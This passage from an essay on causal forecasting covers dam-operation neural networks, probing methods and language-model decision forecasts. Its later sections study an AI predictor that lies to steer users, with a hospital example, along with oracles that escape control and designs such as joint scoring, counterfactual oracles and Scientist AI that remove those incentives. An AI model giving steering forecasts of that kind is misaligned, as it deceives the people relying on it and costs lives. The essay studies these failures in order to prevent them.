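Next-day prediction is a fairly easy test, because a model can infer the previous day's release from daily storage and inflow. When the network simulated years at an unfamiliar reservoir without storage records, its median KGE was 0.73 for releases and 0.59 for storage. The best of three standard rule-based models scored 0.55 for releases, and none exceeded 0.22 for storage. However, the researchers had not adjusted those models to the individual reservoirs.

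This is an explicit behaviour model, since Yu and colleagues used the network to predict operators' decisions. A downstream town could use it to anticipate releases, but an operator who wants to know how a particular release would affect the river needs a network that takes the release as an input and responds to it correctly.

### A network that ignores the release

An invented dam shows how a network can receive the true release and still ignore it. Amounts are in millions of cubic metres a day, and the records cover 100 days:

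| Kind of day | Days | Release | Side streams | Flow at the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, usual release | 49 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Wet, water held back | 1 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Dry | 50 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

One network learns to add the release to the flow from the side streams, which is always correct. Another learns to predict 25 on wet days and 10 on dry days, whatever the release. The second network is wrong on only one day, by 12, and its NSE is about 0.97. With so little error, training does little to correct it, especially if the release records contain measurement errors.

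Suppose the operator asks what would happen on a wet day if the dam released 8 instead of 20. The flow would be 13, but the network that ignores the release would still predict 25. The operator would conclude that holding water back does nothing to prevent a flood.

The prediction of 25 is the sum of 5 from the side streams and 20 from the operator's usual release. The network has therefore implicitly learned to predict the operator's behaviour, and it uses that prediction instead of the decision the operator entered.

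### Supplying the true releases

Researchers can train the same network with and without recorded dam releases and compare how well the two versions predict river flow. If the version with releases does much better, the other version could not infer the releases well enough from the weather alone. It may still have learned the operator's usual pattern and missed only the departures from it.

A small gain is harder to interpret. In the invented example, even perfect use of the releases would raise the NSE by only 0.03, because the operator's habit is regular. The gain would also be small if the dam barely affected the river, or if the network failed to use an informative input. To distinguish these causes, researchers can check how well the weather predicts the releases and score the unusual days separately. On the day in the example when the operator held water back, using the release reduces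 the error from 12 to zero.

Immediately below a dam, the release is nearly the whole flow, so a user who enters the release has already given the network most of what it is supposed to predict. A gauge further downstream provides a better test of whether the network can combine releases with water from other sources.

Some of the gain may also come from what the operators knew about the weather. Suppose they release water early when they expect a storm that the network's weather data miss. A large release is then evidence of rain, and the network may learn to predict more water in the side streams whenever the release is large. This improves its score on past records but misleads an operator who is considering the same release in a dry week.

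### Changing the release while the weather stays the same

A more direct check is to change only the release and see how the predicted flow responds:

response = total change in predicted flow / change in release

The total has to cover several days because water takes time to travel. If little water is lost on the way, the response should be close to 1. In the invented example, reducing the release by 12 does not change the prediction, so the response is 0. A response of 1.3 would mean the network also uses the release as evidence of rain.

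The rest of the scenario has to be physically possible. If the network also receives the reservoir's storage, an extra release of 2 million cubic metres today must lower tomorrow's storage by the same amount. Otherwise the scenario includes water that doesn't exist, and a strange prediction would reveal little about the network. Releases far outside the range of the training records would also be an unfair test.

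A response near 1 shows that the network handles the release correctly over the range tested, which is what the operator needs. The network may still model human behaviour in other ways. For example, it may predict how much water farmers take from the river downstream, or hold an unused estimate of the operator's habit.

A response far from 1 shows that the network is unreliable for choosing releases, but it does not identify the cause. The network may have substituted the operator's usual release for the specified one, or its training data may have contained too few unusual releases to separate their effect from the weather's. The climate emulators had the same difficulty separating the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, even though no human habit was involved.

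Developers can also build the water balance into a network. Yu and colleagues' model tracks storage explicitly and adjusts each release so that the balance holds. This guarantees consistent storage but not realistic decisions, since the model can still release water on the wrong day.

### Probing the cell state

A probe is a small model fitted to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal state. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM to predict flow in 669 British catchments from weather and fixed attributes. They then fitted linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the cell state, to estimate soil moisture and snow. The LSTM had received neither as input. The median correlation between the probes' estimates and a standard reconstruction was 0.77 to 0.90 for soil moisture,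 depending on depth, and 0.84 for snow.

Lees and colleagues did not probe for reservoirs, but suggest that the rest of the cell state may contain information about reservoir management rules. A reservoir's storage depends on all its past releases, by the water balance. So if a network given only weather data encoded storage accurately, it would seem to have estimated those releases. The exception is a reservoir whose storage closely follows the weather whatever the operator does, such as a small one that is full all winter.

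Whether a probe detects such information can depend on which rivers it is fitted to. Lees and colleagues fitted a single snow probe to all 669 catchments and detected nothing, because only 33 had much snow. The probe worked well when they fitted it to just those 33. Researchers probing for reservoir storage should likewise use rivers with large reservoirs.

A probe can also succeed by learning the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang address this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) with a control task, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned answers. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), if selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features.

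Storage is a quantity and not a category, so error is more convenient than accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geographical knowledge, used this measure:

error reduction = 1 − error on the real task / error on the control task

If a probe's typical error is 4 million cubic metres for real storage and 10 million for randomly shuffled storage, the error reduction is 0.6.

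Random shuffling is too easy to beat as a comparison for most dams because storage follows a seasonal schedule. At Bhakra Dam in India, the filling season starts on 21 May. *Optimal Reservoir Operations using Long Short-Term Memory Network* (Singh and Singh, 2021) reports that the water should not rise above 1,650 feet by 31 July or 1,670 feet by 15 August, or reach 1,680 feet before 31 August. A probe could estimate storage there quite well from any network whose cell state reflects the season.

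A stricter control would shuffle storage only between the same dates in different years. The control probe can then learn the usual storage for each date, but not whether storage was high or low in a particular year. If its error is 5 million cubic metres, the error reduction falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which means most of the original reduction came from information about the season. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar method for language models, shuffling answers only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning.

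Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74% accuracy on random labels, only 20 percentage points below its score on the real task, so it looked unselective, although another test suggested the opposite. Control tasks are based on the assumption that a network's internal state cannot help predict random labels. Here, each word kept its own random label throughout, so a state that identified the word could help. Similarly, if researchers gave every calendar date its own random storage value, a probe could learn those values from a network whose internal state encoded the date.

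Weather also complicates probing for releases. In the invented example, a probe could read a release of 20 from any network that distinguishes wet days from dry ones. A network that receives only weather cannot contain more information about a release than the weather does. A network trained only on undammed rivers would be a useful comparison. If a probe reads the releases from it equally well, the information comes from the weather and is not evidence that the other network learned about operators.

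### Removing what the probe found

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it to predict flow. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the information and measure how much worse the predictions become.

A linear probe identifies a direction in the cell state along which estimated storage increases. Let c be the cell state and w that direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of c that lies along w removes what the probe was reading:

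new c = c − (c · w) w

For a two-number cell state c = (3, 1) and a storage direction w = (0.6, 0.8), c · w is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from c leaves (1.44, −1.08). The probe's weighted sum is now 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, and it would be 0 for any storage.

One subtraction is rarely enough because networks may store the same information in several places. Researchers fit a new probe to the altered states and repeat the procedure until no probe of that kind outperforms its control. They have to do this for every day in the sequence, or the network may rebuild the information from later weather. They then run the rest of the network on the altered states and compare its NSE with that of the original network.

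Removing anything from a network may damage it, so researchers should also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. Suppose removing the storage directions lowers the NSE below dams from 0.75 to 0.55, while removing random directions lowers it only to 0.73. If removing the storage directions hardly changes scores on undammed rivers, the network was probably using its estimate of storage to predict the effect of dams. If scores also fall on undammed rivers, the researchers have probably removed general information about how wet the catchment is, which is closely related to storage.

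If the score didn't drop, that would suggest the network doesn't rely on the information, although a non-linear copy that linear probes can't detect could remain. Even a clear drop wouldn't prove that the network models the operator's decisions, because storage is a physical quantity. Researchers would need to repeat the test with releases, preferably with the part of each release that season and recent inflow don't explain. Testing for that unexplained part makes sense only if the network receives some information about the dam in addition to the weather.

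### Testing across a change of operating rule

A new operating rule changes people's decisions but not the valley or the laws of physics. Suppose the operator in the invented example starts releasing 12 instead of 20 on every wet day. Flow on wet days is now 17, but the network that ignores the release still predicts 25, and its NSE falls from 0.97 to −1.6. The network that adds the release to the side streams still predicts the flow perfectly. Such a difference is good evidence that the failing network depended on the operator's old habit.

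The weather may change at the same time as the rule, so researchers should also test the model on a nearby river without a dam. If the NSE falls by 0.30 below the dam and by 0.05 on the other river, about 0.25 of the drop is probably due to the new rule. This comparison is unreliable if the rule changed because of a drought, since the drought may affect the two rivers differently.

Operators can also behave differently without changing their rule. At Bhakra, managers reduce releases after the filling season if they expect a shortage:

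share of requested water released = (storage + expected inflow) / total requests

If a reservoir holds 6 units of water, 3 more are expected and users request 12, they receive 75% of their request. When storage plus expected inflow exceeds the requests, they receive everything. A network trained only on wet years would have no reductions in its training data, so it would fail in the first dry year even though the managers were following the same rule.

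If the network's score does not fall after a dam's rule changes, the network may not have depended on the old rule. But the new rule may also have had little effect on flow, or the network may have learned a similar rule from other dams, which Yu and colleagues' results suggest is possible.

The British comparison is a rough version of this test, because it moves networks between rivers that operators control and rivers that they don't. The network trained only on dammed rivers scored 0.58 on undammed ones, where it underestimated flow by 0.12 millimetres a day, apparently because its predictions still included the effects of reservoirs. However, dammed and undammed rivers differ in more than operators' decisions, so a change of rule at a single dam would be stronger evidence. Finding one requires records of when the rules changed, and Ruparell notes that the British dataset does not even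 record when reservoirs stopped operating.

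## Language models asked what follows from a decision

Users can describe a decision to a language model in a sentence, so they can ask about decisions for which nobody has built a simulator. But language models learn from human writing, which contains a lot about why people make decisions. Just as the river network in the dam example filled in the operator's usual release, a language model may fill in the events that usually lead to a decision, and these can influence its forecast more than the decision itself does.

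### A pause that predicts a disaster

In September 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, published an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It took the role of a senior policymaker and asked the model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model answered 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it did not.

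The model estimated only a 1.5% chance that the pause would become law, because the president and Congress favoured rapid AI development and were unlikely to reverse course within weeks unless a shock forced them to. A shock that large would also make large damages likely, so the model's explanation did not attribute the damages to the pause.

Some invented numbers reproduce both forecasts. Out of 10,000 possible futures, suppose 500 contain a shock:

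| | Futures with a pause | Futures without | Chance of disaster with a pause | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 135 | 365 | 68% | 80% |
| No shock | 15 | 9,485 | 4% | 5% |

Conditioning averages over the futures in which each decision occurs:

with a pause: (135 × 68% + 15 × 4%) / 150 ≈ 62%

without: (365 × 80% + 9,485 × 5%) / 9,850 ≈ 8%

Intervening keeps the chance of a shock at 5% whatever Congress does:

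with a pause: 0.05 × 68% + 0.95 × 4% = 7.2%

without: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 8.8%

In this example, a pause makes disaster less likely whether or not there is a shock, yet the conditional forecast of disaster is almost eight times higher with a pause. An insurer who hears on the news that the law has passed should use the 62% forecast, but a policymaker who used it to decide how to vote would oppose a law that reduces the risk.

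The policymaker could get the intervening figures by asking the model separately about futures with and without a shock, then weighting the answers by today's chance of each. This works only if the policymaker thinks of every important circumstance that could lead to both a pause and a disaster.

Checking the pause forecasts for consistency would not reveal that they are the wrong figures for choosing a policy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a model's answers obey the rules of probability, and finds that consistency on conditional questions is strongly correlated with forecasting accuracy. The pause forecasts are consistent with each other if the model's overall probability of disaster is about 8.8%, since 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% ≈ 8.8%.

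*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models learn conditional distributions from text and do not directly learn what interventions cause, so the user must judge whether the models' advice is causally valid. But text also includes reports of experiments and explanations of causes. Opus 5 gave a conditional probability, as it had been asked to, and its explanation correctly identified the shock as a common cause.

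### FutureSearch's remedy

FutureSearch now offers what it calls decision forecasts, which are meant to estimate what a choice would cause. It recommends them only under four conditions:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to explain how its members came to agree.
- That person supplies the context.
- The decision will be made soon, which leaves little time for other events to influence it.
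- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise a "no" this month may turn into a "yes" next month, and the options are no longer distinct.

The software then adds a paragraph to the question instructing the model to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecasts should include other people's reactions, such as a public grant attracting further donors. FutureSearch uses no causal diagram or list of confounders, and says its approach comes from practice rather than theory.

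The second condition has some theoretical support. A forecaster who already knows everything a decision was based on learns nothing new from the decision, just as the council's gritting added no information for a predictor that already had the road temperature. The instruction to treat options as hypotheticals goes further, because a model that follows it will not use the choice as evidence at all.

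The pause does not meet the first condition, since hundreds of legislators would have to agree to it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix this example, so there is no second pair of forecasts to compare with 62% and 8%. It still recommends ordinary conditional forecasts in its documentation for conditions that the user does not control.

The company's main demonstration is about charitable grants, which meet all four conditions much better. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding, for a total cost of $57. For each proposal, the system forecast whether an outside body would make a costly, documented use of the work by the end of 2028. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, with the same instructions about hypotheticals:

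| Proposal | Amount requested | FutureSearch, no grant | FutureSearch, full grant | Claude Code, no grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 55% |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 25% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 28% |

For the GPAI Policy Lab, FutureSearch's system and Claude Code differ by 17 percentage points on what would happen without a grant, slightly more than the 16 points by which FutureSearch expects the full grant to help. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in their research. Claude Code found that the lab's head advises the European Union on its AI law, which FutureSearch's system missed, but Claude Code also accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters.

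Nobody can yet say which system is more accurate, because the forecasts do not resolve until the end of 2028. Even then, each organisation will have received only one amount from the donor, so its results under any other amount will remain unknown. FutureSearch cites its record on thousands of other questions, but as with the booster projections, a system can forecast outcomes well and still misjudge the difference between two options. A funder could test the predicted differences by choosing at random which of its equally rated applications to fund, then comparing the results with the forecasts.

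### Tests against experiments

The best independent evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which receiving a treatment is not evidence about the person who receives it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models economists' pre-registered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. Almost all the studies were randomised trials. The models had no internet access, and their knowledge ended before the results appeared.

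The table shows errors for 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The errors are in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The models' uncertainty ranges were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when study plans were longer. This fits FutureSearch's emphasis on context, but studies with long plans may also be easier to predict for other reasons.

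These are good forecasts of what an intervention causes. But the study plans given to the models specified that researchers would assign the treatment at random, so forecasting the effects did not require ignoring what an unusual decision would normally reveal. The pause forecast went wrong because it took that information into account.

An earlier test gave weaker evidence. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 published experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Descriptions of some of these experiments may have been in the models' training data.

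Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether models notice on their own that past decisions affected the data. They asked 11 models to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The code should have predicted what would happen without an intervention, such as an investigation of a family, even though many people in the records had received one. One correct method is to train only on people who had not received the intervention.

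| Share of responses with suitable code | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The description explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but it did not name a statistical method or state exactly what to predict. This supports FutureSearch's view that a plain description can be enough for recent models, though writing code is a different task from forecasting. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in their explanations but did not deal with it in the code, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the accompanying number is right.

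Researchers can run the same simulated world with and without a decision, which they cannot do in reality. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. In the copies, they either changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, then let the game continue. All nine language models made better forecasts on average when told about the change.

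A control test makes this harder to interpret. A meaningless condition left Claude Opus 4.5's error score almost unchanged (0.165 compared with 0.169), while the real change of government raised it to 0.360. The model clearly responded to the content of the change, but not necessarily in the right way. Lee and colleagues describe these runs as demonstrations. The rival civilisations also follow fixed rules, so the test provides little evidence about how people would react.

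Models do less well at predicting how whole communities will behave or at designing a study. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined five rule changes to the fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Language models had some success predicting whether activity would rise or fall afterwards, but simulations guided by the models matched the daily numbers poorly. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drew on 744 social science studies and found that leading models struggled to reason about policy interventions and how to measure their effects.

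### When a false forecast scores better

A model may have an incentive to answer falsely even if it understands the question. Only the outcome of the option the user chose can be observed, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. A predictor rewarded for accuracy could therefore gain by giving false forecasts that steer the user towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit where patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. The unit gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 70%. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care and a risk of 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to ordinary care and a risk of 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score because it is the highest that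 does not trigger extra care, but withholding that care leads to the most deaths.

Asking for one forecast per option seems to solve this, because the hospital can then compare 20% with 90%. Suppose the predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that scores closer to zero are better. If it answers honestly, the hospital chooses extra care and the expected score is

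0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50

If it falsely claims that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital chooses ordinary care. The predictor's forecast of 90% for ordinary care is correct, and its expected score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33

The lie improves the predictor's score because a death rate of 90% is more predictable than one of 20%. Nobody discovers the lie because no patient receives extra care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a user who always picks the best-looking option will get the best one.

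Today's language models do not necessarily steer their users. Training on past records alone does not reward a model for influencing events, because its answers could not have affected the past. Hudson lists several ways in which steering might still arise, including a model searching for whichever answer will score best and companies keeping the models that appear most accurate once deployed. None of the tests described above checked for steering.

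### Joint scoring rules

Two earlier remedies require a lot from the user. One is to choose at random often enough that every option has some chance of being tried, which few hospitals would accept for a treatment they believe to be deadly. The other is to let the predictor make the decision and reward it for the result, which requires the user to score how good every possible outcome would be.

Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and scores each against the others:

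predictor's score = its accuracy − average accuracy of the other predictors

For each option, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast that any predictor gave, and then picks the option that looks best. Suppose predictors A and B both say that 90% would die with ordinary care:

| Forecast deaths with extra care | Hospital's choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
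| Both say 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20%, B says 95% | Extra care | +1.91 | −1.91 |
| Both say 95% | Ordinary care | 0 | 0 |

A predictor no longer gains by steering the hospital towards ordinary care, because the easier prediction benefits both predictors equally and the gain cancels out. If both give dishonest forecasts, either one can gain 1.91 by switching to an honest one. A predictor also gains nothing by making a bad option look good, because the hospital would choose that option and the false forecast would score worse than an honest one.

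Hudson proves that with this method, the user gets the best option and honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor could do better by changing only its own answers. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive rules like this one can achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. The predictors also have no positive reason to be accurate about options that the user rejects. A user who wants accurate forecasts for those options too can sometimes choose at random among the options that seem acceptable, without ever trying a terrible one.

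Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded them during training for influencing the choice. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about all the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. Accuracy and the user's results both kept rising when the networks competed. Competition also reduced this influence in networks that had already learned to exert it. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model advising on real decisions.

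Joint scoring makes forecasts honest but not always causal. Hudson's user decides from the forecasts alone, so the predictors can infer nothing else from the choice. If a policymaker also acted on secret news of a shock, the predictors would earn the best scores by treating a vote for the pause as evidence of that news, and both would honestly report something like 62%.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

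In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove any incentive for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, to influence people. They assume the worst case, a superintelligent oracle that would use its answers to escape human control if it could gain by doing so.

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each answer has a small chance of erasure, in which an automated system hides it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden, because influencing readers cannot earn it a reward.

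In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict 6, which is the correct profit if nobody reads the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct if people read it, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

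This design suits questions about events that the answer will not change much. It is harder to use for decisions, because the oracle learns about an option only if someone carries it out during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. If they also chose the patients at random, the oracle would learn the effect of giving the treatment, but nobody could run such a trial for a national pause on AI training.

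Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A funder choosing a research project could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, which would provide a comparison that an ordinary grant lacks. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its choice did than the random one.

The counterfactual oracle also fails if people ask again after an erasure. They would still want an answer, and a second oracle's reply could influence the events that determine the first oracle's reward. Rubi and Johannes describe the same difficulty in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, using the example of two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, so together they could still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

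### Question, training data and capability

Kumar and Garrabrant argue for predictors that contain little information about people, but supplying the decision to a language model changes only what the user asks. Opus 5's explanation included a figure of 1.5% for how likely Congress was to pass a pause and an account of why politicians would act, though nobody had asked for that likelihood. The paragraph FutureSearch added requires more modelling of people, because the model must predict how everyone else would respond to each option.

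Vivalt's results show that these models have already learned a lot about people. Given little more than a description of a planned study, they predicted how participants would respond, and a prompt does not remove what they have learned. Stating the decision may still make a forecast more useful, but it does almost nothing for Kumar and Garrabrant's aim.

A developer could withhold training data instead. This is easy for a river model, which can learn from rainfall and flow alone, but a language model that had never seen human writing could not understand a decision stated in English. The realistic choice is how much more data on human behaviour to add. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions matched human responses in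 new studies 36% better. A developer who left out such data would give up that improvement, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from ordinary text.

The third possibility is to remove the capability after training. Rubi and Johannes consider removing just the oracle's knowledge that it exists, and think that even this would be hard to do reliably and might hurt performance. The oracle might infer this fact again from something as simple as knowing that machines can make predictions. Knowledge of how people think is far more widespread in text, so it would probably be even harder to remove.

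Developers would also need to check that the model had lost the ability to predict people's behaviour. A model that refuses to make such predictions may still be able to. Better tests would be to ask it to forecast the results of new experiments, as in Vivalt's study, and to probe its internal state. One poor result would not be enough to show that the ability had gone. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' statistics about populations are often substantially wrong, yet similar models can predict how people respond to a treatment. A system could also mislead the person reading its answers even if its population statistics were inaccurate.

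### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would keep the ability to predict people but remove the incentive to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues want its Predictor to forecast even the effects of its own answers once people read them, whereas the counterfactual oracle ignores those effects. But training would not reward the Predictor for the hospital's choice, so it should have no incentive to make ordinary care look better than extra care.

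The proposal also changes how the system learns from human writing, by adding a step called contextualization that separates what people said from what is true. If a politician says that a pause would ruin the economy, the training data would record that the politician said so, with the date and source. A separate form would be reserved for facts, such as direct measurements and proven statements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that the Predictor would then have no incentive to imitate deceptive or self-preserving text.

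Contextualization does not reduce the information the system has about people, and may increase it. LawZero describes the aim as explaining human text instead of imitating it, and explaining why a politician made a claim requires some idea of what that politician knows and wants. It is also uncertain how well contextualization would work, because Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for it but no complete algorithm.

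Honesty alone would not correct the pause forecast either. The Predictor returns Q(y|x), its estimate of the probability of y given that x is true. If x is "the United States legislates a pause in 2026", an honest and accurate answer would still include the chance that a shock came first. The user would have to describe the pause as imposed from outside, or ask about futures with and without a shock. The design might help with the second approach, because the Predictor can average over possible explanations proposed by another component, the Explainer, and a shock would be an obvious candidate.

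This matters more if the system also acts. In an interview introduced by Wiblin (2026), Bengio argues that the same Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would work so well in practice or arrive in time. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted results needs to know what each action would cause. If it used the conditional probability instead, it could reject a useful precaution, just as the council would have stopped gritting its roads.
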